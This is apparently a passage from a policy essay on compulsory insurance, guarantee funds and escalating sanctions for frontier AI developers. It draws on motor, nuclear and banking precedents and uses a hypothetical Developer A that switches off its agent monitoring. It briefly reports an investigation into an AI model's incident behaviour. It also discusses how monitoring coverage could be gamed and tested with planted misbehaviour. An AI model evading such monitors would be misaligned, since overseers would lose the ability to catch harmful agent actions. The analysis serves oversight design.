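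The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training, the two things an insurer would most want to know. The researchers also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had a lot of material to read and little time, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and warned that the agents had probably made errors nobody caught. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it disclosed in the report any redactions that were important to the conclusions.

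A month earlier, METR had set out what a fuller inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said outside experts should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

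A scheme that relied on causation should make this access a condition of cover and require developers to preserve a copy of any model involved in a serious incident. OpenAI had good reason to lock its model away, but a court can learn what a skipped evaluation would have found only if someone can still run the model under safe conditions. Records of smaller incidents would help too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare collect data on near-misses as well as accidents, and use them to find patterns. With enough such data, experts could say how often tests like the skipped one had revealed a fault.

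### Duties whose breach seldom causes a loss

The main objection to a causal test is that it leaves some duties without a sanction. A late report almost never causes a disaster, and nobody may be able to say what a missing evaluation would have shown. English commercial law already has this problem with mere conditions in insurance contracts. When one is breached, the insurer cannot refuse the claim and can only seek damages, a remedy that Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* calls "of little use" because the insurer rarely suffers a significant loss.

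Reports and tests matter to an AI scheme because the insurer and the state use them to learn what they are covering. A developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to skip a test. If a breach counts only when it is proven to have caused the loss, that developer could benefit from the uncertainty it created by not testing.

Defenders of the causal test reply that a regulator can fine the developer for each missed report or test, whether or not a loss follows. This is a good answer for reports, because most late reports are not followed by a disaster, and a penalty that requires one would rarely apply. A regulator can impose a fine within weeks, while the developer can still pay it. Skipped evaluations are harder to deter with fines, because a developer might gain far more by launching a model early than it would lose to the fine. The fine would have to grow with that gain,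 or the regulator would need the power to stop the launch.

### Developer A when the breach caused a fifth of the loss

In one version of the earlier example, monitoring would have prevented $6 billion (20%) of Developer A's $30 billion loss. For that version, the table compares a causal test that limits what the victims receive with one that limits only recourse.

| Rule | Victims receive | Insurer, pool and state bear | Bondholders receive | Shareholders keep |
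|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test limits cover, part payment allowed | $28.5 billion | $24 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| Test limits cover, all or nothing | $7.5 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion | $0 |
| Test limits recourse only | $30 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| Full recourse, no causal test | $30 billion | $22.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0 |

If the test limits cover and allows part payment, the victims have to claim the last $6 billion from Developer A. They compete with $6 billion of bonds for its $9 billion of assets, receive 75 cents on the dollar and lose $1.5 billion. They would also have to wait until somebody established the 20%. Victims who took over the developer's claim would also take on its burden of proof, and would have to reconstruct an incident inside a company whose logs they had never seen.

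If the test limits only recourse, the victims receive the full $30 billion without waiting for the investigation. The payers can then argue with Developer A about causation. They may claim $6 billion back from it, and they recover $4.5 billion of that because their claim ranks equally with the bonds.

The causal test does not help Developer A's shareholders here, because recourse of more than $3 billion (10% of the loss) already leaves them with nothing. The $3 billion that the payers give up compared with full recourse goes entirely to the bondholders. The test would help the shareholders of a developer that could repay everything, or Developer A's own shareholders if the breach had caused less than a tenth of the damage.

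The 20% in this example is a share of the damage. Experts might instead conclude that the monitoring had a 20% chance of preventing the whole $30 billion loss. An Australian court would then probably find that the breach did not cause the loss, so the payers would recover nothing and the shareholders would keep their $3 billion. A legislature could choose to charge the developer 20% of the loss in that case too.

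Charging by probability would also match the penalty to the harm. In the earlier example, switching off the monitoring raised the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 2%, so half of the disasters at unmonitored developers would have happened anyway. Full recourse would cost such a developer an expected $600 million a year. Recourse for half the loss would cost it $300 million a year, which is the expected harm that the breach adds. These figures assume that the developer could repay $30 billion after a disaster under full recourse, or $15 billion under half recourse, but Developer A has only $9 billion.

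## Guarantee funds and levies on the rest of the industry

So far, a victim's recovery has depended on one developer's insurer or its reinsurers. A guarantee fund pays victims when no insurer is able to pay or none is obliged to, and it spreads the cost across the industry. A victim would not need to know whether the developer had lied in its insurance application, switched off its monitoring or never bought a policy.

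Supporters of industry levies argue that AI developers as a group owe compensation to victims who had no choice about the risk. They say that all developers profit from the public's tolerance of their products and can pass a loss on to millions of customers. They therefore see compensation as a running cost of the industry, regardless of what any one developer or its insurer did.

### The Motor Insurers' Bureau and Daniel Colley

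A crash near Telford in March 2015 left Daniel Colley, a 19-year-old passenger, partly paralysed in all four limbs. The driver, Dylan Shuker, owned the car, but his father had bought the insurance. The High Court's *Colley v Shuker & Ors* (2020) records that the father had wrongly told the insurer that he was the registered keeper and that only he and his partner would drive the car. Fifteen months after the crash, the insurer obtained a declaration that it could treat the policy as void. British law allowed this at the time, so in 2019 a judge struck out Colley's claim against the insurer.

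Colley turned to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a company that has compensated victims of uninsured and untraced drivers since 1946. Every authorised motor insurer in Britain must belong to it and help fund it. But the MIB's agreement with the government excluded passengers who knew that the driver had no insurance, and Colley had known. He therefore relied directly on European law, which required each state to have a body that compensated victims when compulsory insurance did not cover their losses.

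The MIB replied that European law obliged it to pay only if the vehicle was unidentified or had no policy at the time of the accident. If the MIB was right, Colley could not claim from the insurer, because the policy was void, or from the MIB, because the car had a policy when it crashed.

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022). European law did not let an insurer use a policyholder's false statement against a victim, so Britain had failed to ensure the required cover, and the fund had to make up for it. Colley's knowledge did not defeat his claim either, because the European exclusion applied to passengers who knew that the vehicle was uninsured, and this vehicle was insured until the insurer avoided the policy.

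Britain has since changed that rule, and Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor insurance* considers the case mainly of historical interest. It is still a useful warning for anyone drafting an AI statute, because if a fund had to pay only for "uninsured developers", its lawyers could point out that Developer A had a policy on the day of the disaster. The statute should instead make the fund pay any valid claim that remains unpaid after a fixed period, for whatever reason. Seven years passed between Colley's crash and the appeal ruling, and the courts spent much of that time deciding who should pay.

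If a motor insurer and the guarantee fund disagree about which of them owes the victim, European law requires the state to ensure that one of them pays her without delay. They can argue about reimbursement afterwards.

### When the insurer itself fails

The same European rules once did not cover victims when the insurer had become insolvent, as the Court of Appeal noted. *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) closed that gap. Each member state must have a body that compensates residents when the responsible motor insurer enters bankruptcy or winding-up proceedings. The body must cover at least the compulsory minimum, which for injuries is €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim. It has three months to make an offer or explain why it will not, and another three months to pay once the victim accepts. It cannot require the victim to prove that the driver is unable or unwilling to pay.

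The fund may not recover its payment from a driver whose policy would have covered the accident, because he had bought insurance and did not cause the insurer's collapse. An AI scheme could distinguish developers in the same way. A developer that met its conditions should not have to repay the fund merely because its insurer failed, but Developer A should, because it would have lost its cover for the breach even if its insurer had stayed solvent.

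The directive also determines which country ultimately pays. Suppose a French driver's insurer, authorised in Ireland, becomes insolvent. The French body pays the French victim and reclaims the money from the Irish body, which normally has six months to reimburse it. If Ireland funds its body through a levy, it may charge only insurers it has authorised. The cost therefore falls on the country whose regulator was responsible for supervising the insurer.

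AI harm crosses borders more easily than car accidents do, and most of the leading developers are American. A European fund could pay the European victims of an American developer, but without a treaty, no American fund would reimburse it. A levy on European developers would then charge companies with no connection to the disaster and no influence over the company that caused it.

### American guaranty associations

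American states deal with insolvent insurers through guaranty associations, which insurers selling cover in the state must join. When an insurer fails, the association pays its outstanding claims and levies the other members. NCOIL, a group of state legislators, was due to reconsider its template for the laws governing these associations, the *Post-Assessment Property and Liability Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2026), in July 2026. "Post-assessment" means that the levy comes after the failure.

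These associations generally take over the failed insurer's defences along with its duties. If Developer A's insurer could lawfully have refused a claim, the association could refuse it too. The model is therefore useful mainly for its limits on what victims receive and what members pay.

Guaranty associations cap what they pay on most claims, but usually pay injured workers their full compensation. According to the *2024 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Acts*, published by the associations' national body, NCIGF, the cap is $300,000 per claim in Alabama, Arizona and Arkansas and $500,000 in Alaska.

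A ceiling like this protects individuals far better than it protects companies. If Developer A had cost 30,000 people $1 million each, a $300,000 limit would give them $9 billion of the $30 billion they lost. If it had cost 300 companies $100 million each, they would receive $90 million for the same total loss. A legislature might want that result, because a large company can buy insurance for its own losses and an ordinary person often cannot. But it would be a mistake to tell the public that such a fund had fully compensated victims.

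Many associations also exclude the wealthy. Alabama applies a net worth threshold of $25 million to a policyholder's own claims. Arkansas sets the threshold at $50 million and also applies it to third-party claims. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Model Act* (2023), the state insurance regulators' template law, makes this exclusion optional.

Exclusions for third-party claims usually depend on the policyholder's wealth, on the assumption that a rich company can pay its own victims. This rule would be dangerous for AI, because a developer could be worth $100 billion in December and insolvent by March, and its victims would lose the fund's protection because of the December accounts. Any wealth exclusion in a statute should depend on the victim's own means.

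The regulators' template also caps each insurer's yearly levy at 2% of its premiums from the previous year, according to NCIGF. Alabama's cap is 1% for most kinds of insurance. These caps prevent one failure from ruining the surviving insurers, but they can delay claim payments if the failure is large.

Insurers often pass the cost of the levy on to others. In Alabama, Arizona and Arkansas, they can deduct 20% of it from their premium taxes each year, so taxpayers gradually absorb the cost. Alaska allows a surcharge on policyholders. In Wisconsin and Wyoming, insurers recover the money through their rates, according to NCIGF. AI developers would presumably ask for similar relief. Letting them deduct a levy from their taxes would shift much of the cost of the industry's layer back to the state, which already bears the layer above it.

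### Retrospective premiums for nuclear operators

The closest precedent for Developer A's industry pool is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability. Each reactor operator buys ordinary insurance, which forms a first layer of about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country owes a retrospective premium, including those whose reactors had no accident.

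Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 inflation adjustment implies roughly $15 billion, since it set the maximum charge at about $158 million per reactor for each accident and there are some 95 reactors. An operator can be required to pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years.

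Nuclear plant operators have reasons to watch one another. Trout writes that members of their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice among them. In one case a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

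It is less clear that the retrospective premium produced this vigilance. Congress introduced the premium in 1975, but the operators founded INPO only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout himself attributes the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation. The premium may have helped, but a legislature should not expect a levy alone to lead AI developers to create something like INPO.

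No accident has ever drawn on the second layer, so the operators have never had to pay for one another's accidents. The Act shows that an industry can accept such a liability in advance, but nobody knows how willingly it would pay.

### Evidence that guarantee funds encourage risk

American states introduced insurance guaranty funds at different times, which lets economists compare insurers' behaviour before and after. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, examined the investments of property and casualty insurers. These should have become safer if the threat of a levy made insurers police one another, or riskier if the funds encouraged risk because customers no longer had to worry about an insurer's solvency.

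Insurers owned by shareholders became riskier, but mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, did not. This makes sense, because shareholders keep the profit from a successful gamble, while a guarantee fund pays part of the cost of a failed one.

*The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem Associated with Government Guarantees* (Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan, 1997) found that life insurers held riskier assets in states where taxpayers ultimately bore the cost of failures than in states where other insurers did. The prospect of paying for a rival's failure may therefore encourage some restraint, provided that the industry cannot pass the cost to the state. This is another reason to refuse AI developers a tax deduction for the levies.

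Both studies concern investment portfolios, which regulators and competitors can see in an insurer's accounts. It is much harder for outsiders to see that an AI developer has switched off its monitoring, so rivals are less likely to notice, even if they have a strong reason to look.

A victims' fund is also less likely than an insurance guaranty fund to encourage careless choices. Insurance customers choose their insurer, so protecting them removes a reason to choose a sound one. A stranger harmed by an AI agent never chose the developer, so paying her cannot make her choose more carelessly. Business customers do choose the developer, but a fund could pay them a smaller share of their losses so they still have a reason to ask about safeguards.

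The result for mutual insurers is also only partly reassuring. Trout and colleagues expect their proposed developer-owned mutual to promote good practice and fund safety research. But the dangerous decisions would still be made inside the developers, several of which have outside shareholders who want growth. A mutual can restrain developers only if it can inspect its members and charge careless members more or expel them.

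### Collecting the money before or after the disaster

A fund that collects contributions in advance can pay victims at once. It also collects from the company that later causes the disaster, which may be insolvent by the time a levy is imposed afterwards. The yearly charge can vary with each developer's safety record, which gives developers some financial incentive to take care. Trout's proposed fee for each training run would work this way, and California's wildfire fund also holds money in advance.

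A disaster could come before the fund is large enough to cover it. If five developers each paid $500 million a year, the fund would need almost six years to reach $14.5 billion. If Developer A's disaster came at the end of the second year, the fund would hold $5 billion, of which Developer A had contributed $1 billion. If no disaster came, the money would go unused, and a government short of cash might be tempted to borrow it.

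A levy charged after the loss ties up no money in advance and raises only what the victims need. But it depends on the surviving developers being able to pay, and any sensible limit on the yearly charge delays the money. Suppose a statute capped the levy at 2% of annual revenue and each of the four other developers had revenue of $50 billion. Together they would pay $4 billion a year, so raising the $14.5 billion would take nearly four years.

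Someone would have to lend the fund the difference. The state is the obvious lender, since it can borrow cheaply and already backs the scheme. It would also bear the risk that another developer failed before the fund repaid the loan.

Catastrophe bonds are a partial alternative. Investors put money into a trust at the start and earn a high return, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is there whatever happens to the developers. But this protection is expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

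The most practical combination is probably a modest fund collected in advance, backed by a capped levy and a state loan. The fund would pay the first claims while the scheme's administrators worked out who owed the rest.

### Four rivals and a $14.5 billion bill

If five solvent members split Developer A's industry layer equally, each would owe $2.9 billion. If Developer A cannot contribute, the other four would each owe about $3.6 billion. That share would rise to $4.8 billion if one of the four then failed, and to $7.25 billion if two did. Each failure makes another more likely because the remaining members owe more.

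Guaranty associations can tolerate this because they have many members and a single failure rarely threatens them all. A fund for frontier AI companies would have only a few members, whose models may share the same flaw and who rely on the confidence of the same investors. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier company. A government might also suspend similar models while it investigated. The levy would therefore come due just when the members had lost customers and could borrow only on bad terms.

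How the levy is divided also matters. Suppose the four companies had yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. An equal levy of $3.6 billion each would exceed the smallest company's entire revenue. A levy proportional to revenue would take 14.5% of each company's revenue, or $290 million from the smallest. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a company with few sales may be training a very capable model. The computing power used in training might be a better basis, though developers would then have a reason to understate it.

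Supporters of a levy, such as Trout and colleagues, argue that making the industry pay for harm caused by a bankrupt member would encourage it to police itself. The earlier figures give this argument some support. The breach doubles the yearly risk of disaster to 2%, which adds $145 million a year to the four rivals' expected costs if they bear the whole layer. That is more than twice the $60 million that Developer A's own shareholders would risk under a strict policy.

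However, each rival's share of the $145 million is only about $36 million. An inspection programme that cost $50 million a year would be well worth it for the four together, but any one of them would lose money by funding it alone, so each would prefer that another paid. A joint inspection body could solve this, as INPO did for nuclear operators.

Rivalry between AI developers is a harder problem for mutual policing. If Developer A caused a disaster, a competitor might well win its customers, whereas a power company does not usually win the customers of a distant utility whose reactor fails. That business could be worth more than the competitor's $3.6 billion levy, in which case the competitor would have little reason to prevent the disaster. Developers also guard their methods closely, so they would resist inspection by competitors, and competition authorities would worry about five companies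 meeting to set common rules. Independent staff who report to the regulator could reduce all of these concerns, but developers would then police each other less than supporters suggest.

Critics reply that the levy penalizes careful developers. A developer that spent heavily on monitoring would owe as much for a rival's disaster as one that had spent nothing and been lucky, and the payment might come out of its safety budget. The cost could also deter companies from entering a market that already has very few.

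The critics are right that an equal levy does not reward care. A scheme could base each member's share partly on inspection results, so that a developer with repeated failures paid, say, twice as much as one with none. Careful developers would still pay something for a disaster they did not cause. In return, they would get a state guarantee above the industry layer, and the public might be less inclined to shut down the whole industry after one accident.

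The amount that careful developers pay also depends on whether the fund tries to recover money from Developer A. The table assumes that the victims receive their full $30 billion and that the four rivals split their costs equally.

| What Developer A pays | Each rival bears | The state bears | Developer A's shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.6 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |
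| Only its own fifth of the industry layer | $2.9 billion | $15 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Recourse, shared among the payers in proportion | $2.7 billion | $11.25 billion | $0 |
| Recourse, state recovers first | $3.6 billion | $7.5 billion | $0 |
| Recourse, industry pool recovers first | $1.75 billion | $15 billion | $0 |

Developer A has $3 billion left after its bonds, so it could pay its own fifth, $2.9 billion, if nobody else pursued it. That ordinary contribution would take nearly everything its shareholders have left without any inquiry into the breach, but only because the two amounts are so close. The same charge would barely affect the shareholders of a richer developer, so a fund still needs recourse against members that break the conditions.

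Letting the industry pool recover first would halve the rivals' burden and answer much of the complaint that careful developers are being punished. But it would weaken the rivals' reason to police Developer A. If they expected to bear only $7 billion together, the breach would add $70 million a year to their expected costs instead of $145 million. Taxpayers would also lose the $7.5 billion that the state could have recovered by going first. A legislature that wanted developers to police one another would have to leave the rivals with a substantial part of the loss and give them an inspection body through which they could prevent it.

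## Escalating sanctions before exclusion

If an inspection body found Developer A's monitoring switched off, it would need a way to make the company switch it back on. One option is a series of escalating sanctions, starting with a higher premium within days and ending, if the developer still does nothing, with exclusion from public reinsurance. Supporters hope that developers would correct most breaches after the early sanctions, before anyone was harmed, so that the state would rarely have to choose between paying for a disaster and refusing to pay.

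Unlike refusal and recourse, a surcharge takes effect before any disaster, while the developer can still pay it. A regulator is also more likely to impose a small penalty for a monitoring fault than to expel a major company over one. Escalating sanctions would also apply to a developer that drops its safeguards between renewals, a lapse that Stetler's eligibility criteria could miss.

### Why Congress limited bank regulators' discretion

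American bank regulators have worked with such a ladder since the early 1990s. Banks resemble developers with public reinsurance, because a public fund insures their deposits and bears part of the loss if they fail. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007), Congress created the ladder to correct weak oversight during the banking crisis of the 1980s. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

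GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviews a sample of 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half the cases, regulators neither got the bank to raise its capital nor corrected the underlying problem. They could choose freely among sanctions and preferred to work informally with the banks. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, and GAO judged that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases. Regulators may have been toughest where they expected results, so the sample does not prove that stronger sanctions caused the improvement, but it suggests that regulators waited too long.

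Regulators have an understandable reason to delay closing a troubled bank, because closure brings complaints at once, whereas the bank might recover if it stays open. A regulator of a popular AI company would feel the same pressure. To counter this pressure in banking, GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices. Congress adopted the tripwires in December 1991 as prompt corrective action, but tied the required steps to a bank's capital instead of its practices.

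### How prompt corrective action works

A bank's capital is roughly what would remain for its shareholders if it sold its assets and repaid its debts. This capital absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. The eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories* lists the current thresholds for national banks.

| Category | Total risk-based capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
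|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

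The first three ratios give safe assets less weight than risky ones, while the leverage ratio counts all assets equally. To qualify for either of the top two categories, a bank must meet all of that category's thresholds. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital. A loss of $1.5 billion would cut its leverage ratio to about 3.6% and make it undercapitalized. A loss of $3.5 billion would leave its capital at about 1.6% of its assets and make it critically undercapitalized.

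The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, sets consequences for each category. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital, which any parent company must guarantee up to a limit. The bank cannot expand its assets until the regulator accepts the plan, and it needs approval to buy companies, open branches or enter new lines of business.

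If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, or fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan, the regulator must take at least one action from a list, such as making the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, stop a risky activity or dismiss directors. The bank also cannot pay senior executives bonuses without the regulator's permission.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, which usually means closing the bank. The regulator may do something else only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees and the regulator records why the alternative is better. That exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new decision. If the bank's capital stays critically low into the following year, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank passes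 several tests and the heads of the regulator and the FDIC both certify that they do not expect it to fail.

### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis was the ladder's first serious test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories and 270 of them failed, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Of the other 299, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without first entering those categories.

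All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had bypassed the escalating sanctions. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures compare only banks that failed, so they cannot show how many failures the ladder prevented. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the thresholds require to avoid the restrictions. That could be the ladder's greatest benefit, but the officials were describing their own system. The fall in failures from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004 does not show how many the ladder prevented either, because the economy grew strongly over those years.

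The evidence is clearer that capital fell too late to be a useful warning. Nearly half of the banks that failed after entering the process had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters. For 40% of them, regulators first acted under the ladder when the bank was already significantly or critically undercapitalized. Loans that borrowers had stopped repaying gave an earlier signal. At the end of 2007, before most of the failures, such loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1% at healthy banks.

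Regulators had often identified troubled banks well before they failed. Among failed banks that had been on a watch list, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet half of the 60 banks whose enforcement records GAO examined from January 2008 to June 2009 had faced no action outside the ladder until the last 180 days before they failed. The compulsory steps came too late, and regulators had not used their discretion to act sooner. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a joint review by the regulators' inspectors general, concluded that regulators had applied the ladder properly but that its reliance on capital limited its effect.

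### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever looking short of capital. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts its parent company's common equity at 12% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the 6.5% a bank needs to count as well capitalized. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, had 10% and was officially well capitalized. The FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its fund $22.5 billion, and the government protected even deposits above the insurance limit.

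SVB had invested in long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, explains that accounting rules let banks hold such securities without reporting the fall in their market price. SVB's customers were also unusually likely to leave, because most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit. Banking Dive reports that after SVB disclosed a $1.8 billion loss, customers tried to withdraw more than $42 billion in one day. That was about a quarter of its deposits, and the run was too fast for a 45-day deadline for a recovery plan to have helped.

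Supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. In 2021 they criticised its planning for a sudden loss of deposits, and by the time it failed it had 31 unresolved safety warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). They began work on an enforcement action in the summer of 2022 but had not finished it when the bank collapsed. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

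The ladder would not have helped the regulators much. They can treat a bank that operates unsafely as if it were one category lower, but a well capitalized bank would then only drop to adequately capitalized, which brings few restrictions. They had other powers, but no rule required them to use those powers by a certain date. A ladder for AI would fail in the same way if it relied on a measure that stayed healthy while the danger grew.

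### Penalties for indemnified nuclear contractors

A state can also punish safety violations without changing the cover that protects victims. The US Energy Department pays private contractors to run nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, and under the Price-Anderson Act it indemnifies them for nuclear accidents. A contractor that breaks the department's safety rules keeps its indemnity, but amendments to the act in 1988 allow the department to fine it. They also allow prison sentences for directors, officers and employees who knowingly and wilfully commit violations that cause a nuclear accident, or would have caused one if left undetected.

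Personal penalties would be useful for AI because they do not depend on what the company can pay. An executive who orders engineers to switch off the monitoring could fear prison even if the company has too little money to pay damages. Fines on the company need to be large enough to deter it. A 2005 amendment caps fines on non-profit nuclear contractors at a year's fees under the contract. A similar cap would do little to deter a developer that expected billions from launching a model early.

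The Energy Department is the contractor's customer and often owns the site, so it can inspect the work and decline to renew the contract. An AI regulator would lack this advantage, so a scheme for AI would have to obtain similar access through its conditions of cover.

### A ladder for AI developers

The following ladder of sanctions is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that cover is compulsory and that an independent body measures what share of a developer's agent activity runs under working monitoring. Each sanction adds to those above it.

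| Sanction | Trigger | Consequence | Time to correct the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher premium | Monitoring covers less than 99% of agent activity, or a required report is a week late | The premium doubles, backdated to the start of the breach | 14 days |
| Larger retention | The time above runs out, or coverage falls below 95% | The developer bears the first $2 billion of any loss and deposits that sum with the scheme | 14 days |
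| Limits on new deployments | The time above runs out, coverage falls below 80%, or the developer skips a required evaluation | The developer cannot run more agents or offer them for new uses | 30 days |
| Loss of cover for new models | The time above runs out, or the developer knowingly files a false report | The developer cannot release new models | 30 days |
| Exclusion | The time above runs out, or the developer repeats a deliberate breach within two years | After 35 days' notice, the scheme stops covering future activity | None, but the developer may reapply |

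The regulator can start partway down the table for a serious breach, because many failing banks deteriorated too fast to pass through each capital category in turn. The correction periods delay the next sanction but do not permit dangerous activity in the meantime. The regulator therefore needs a separate power to stop unmonitored agents at once, much as a bank regulator can order a significantly undercapitalized bank to end an overly risky activity.

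None of the sanctions should reduce what victims receive. A retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears itself, so it could create the same gap that defeated Jason Wells's claim. The insurer should therefore pay Developer A's victims from the first dollar and take the retention from the deposit. Exclusion should leave cover in place for harm from earlier activity. The developer should also have to stop running its models when the notice expires, because later victims would otherwise have no cover. It is doubtful that a state would do this to a dominant developer, but some of the earlier sanctions do not depend on it.

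### What could replace the capital ratio

A developer's capital would show whether it could repay the scheme, but not whether its monitoring was running. Developer A, for example, might have been worth $100 billion on the day it switched its monitoring off.

Monitoring coverage is a more direct measure, and a computer can record it continuously. But a developer could reach full coverage with software that never raises an alert. The regulator could check for this by secretly planting harmless examples of misbehaviour and measuring how many the developer catches within, say, an hour. A developer might still leave its most dangerous 1% of activity unmonitored, so coverage should count agents with access to sensitive systems more heavily than those that answer customer emails.

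The number and age of unresolved safety findings would be another useful measure, and SVB would have stood out on it. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action when a bank leaves a serious concern unresolved at the end of an examination cycle. According to GAO, this rule would have made them consider stronger action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. But examiners could avoid a confrontation by recording fewer findings, and a developer could improve its count by fixing the easy ones first.

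Reported incidents are a poor trigger for sanctions, because developers would then have a reason to stop reporting them. It would be better to penalise developers for incidents they conceal than for those they disclose.

The thresholds would be partly guesswork. GAO could test its bank indicators against almost 300 failures, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in bad loans increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, recommends another ratio based on bad assets as an early warning. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so nobody can say whether a threshold should be set at 95% coverage or 90% would be enough. A regulator could start with the frequency of near-misses and revise the thresholds as data accumulated.

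### Automatic sanctions and regulators' judgement

Supporters of automatic sanctions can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors knew about the problems but did not act in time. Since 2011, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended that bank regulators consider triggers for mandatory action based on risky practices as well as capital. According to GAO, Congress had not acted on a 2024 version of this advice by February 2026. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its own rules on when to escalate.

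The regulators have some reason to be reluctant. FDIC officials told GAO that the warning signs from past crises might be irrelevant to the next one. Federal Reserve officials said that more specific criteria could leave examiners less room to respond to new risks. That objection is stronger in AI, where the risks change faster than in banking.

Automatic triggers also produce false alarms. If an outage at a cloud provider interrupted Developer A's monitoring for a day, a rigid rule might freeze its business over an accident it had already corrected. A looser threshold would avoid this but miss some real dangers, and GAO notes that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. This suggests that AI developers should face strict thresholds for mild, reversible sanctions such as a surcharge, but that exclusion should require more evidence.

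Companies will also adapt to whatever the scheme measures. Plosser (2010), in *Prompt Corrective Action*, warned that firms find ways around heavy-handed rules, but he also did not think regulators' discretion was enough to prevent excessive risk-taking. Adapting to a measure can be harmless or even useful, as when banks hold extra capital to stay clear of a threshold. It becomes a problem when a developer can improve its score without becoming safer, so unannounced tests are more useful than a questionnaire.

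The banking statute makes closure the default final step, but a regulator can depart from it if it writes down its reasons, gets another agency to agree and decides again after 90 days. This is a sensible compromise, and an AI statute could apply the same procedure to every sanction from the deployment limit onwards. It could also copy the rule that an inspector general must investigate and report whenever a bank failure causes a material loss to the fund, because a regulator that expects someone to examine its delays has a reason to avoid them.

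### Developer A on the ladder

Developer A's monitoring is off entirely, so it would face the doubled premium, the $2 billion deposit and the deployment limit as soon as the scheme detected the breach. If the yearly risk rose from 1% to 2%, as in the earlier example, a premium that matched it would rise from $300 million a year to $600 million, ignoring the insurers' costs and anything they might recover. Unlike the threat of refusal, the extra $300 million would cost Developer A more than the $100 million it saved.

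The surcharge works only if someone detects the breach. If the scheme noticed and charged for only a quarter of the time that the monitoring was off, the surcharge would average $75 million a year and Developer A would still gain. Backdating the surcharge helps, provided that the scheme eventually discovers the breach. Early detection also reduces the harm itself, because two weeks without monitoring add about $12 million to the public's expected losses, compared with $300 million for a full year.

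If the disaster comes during those two weeks, the ladder does not determine who pays. Suppose the statute pays victims first and allows recourse, and Developer A has already made its deposit from its $9 billion of assets. The victims receive $30 billion. The payers take the $2 billion deposit and share the other $7 billion with the bondholders. They recover a total of about $7.8 billion, slightly more than the $7.5 billion they would have recovered without a deposit. If the statute allowed no recourse beyond the retention, the payers would recover $2 billion, the bondholders would receive their full $6 billion and the shareholders would keep $1 billion.

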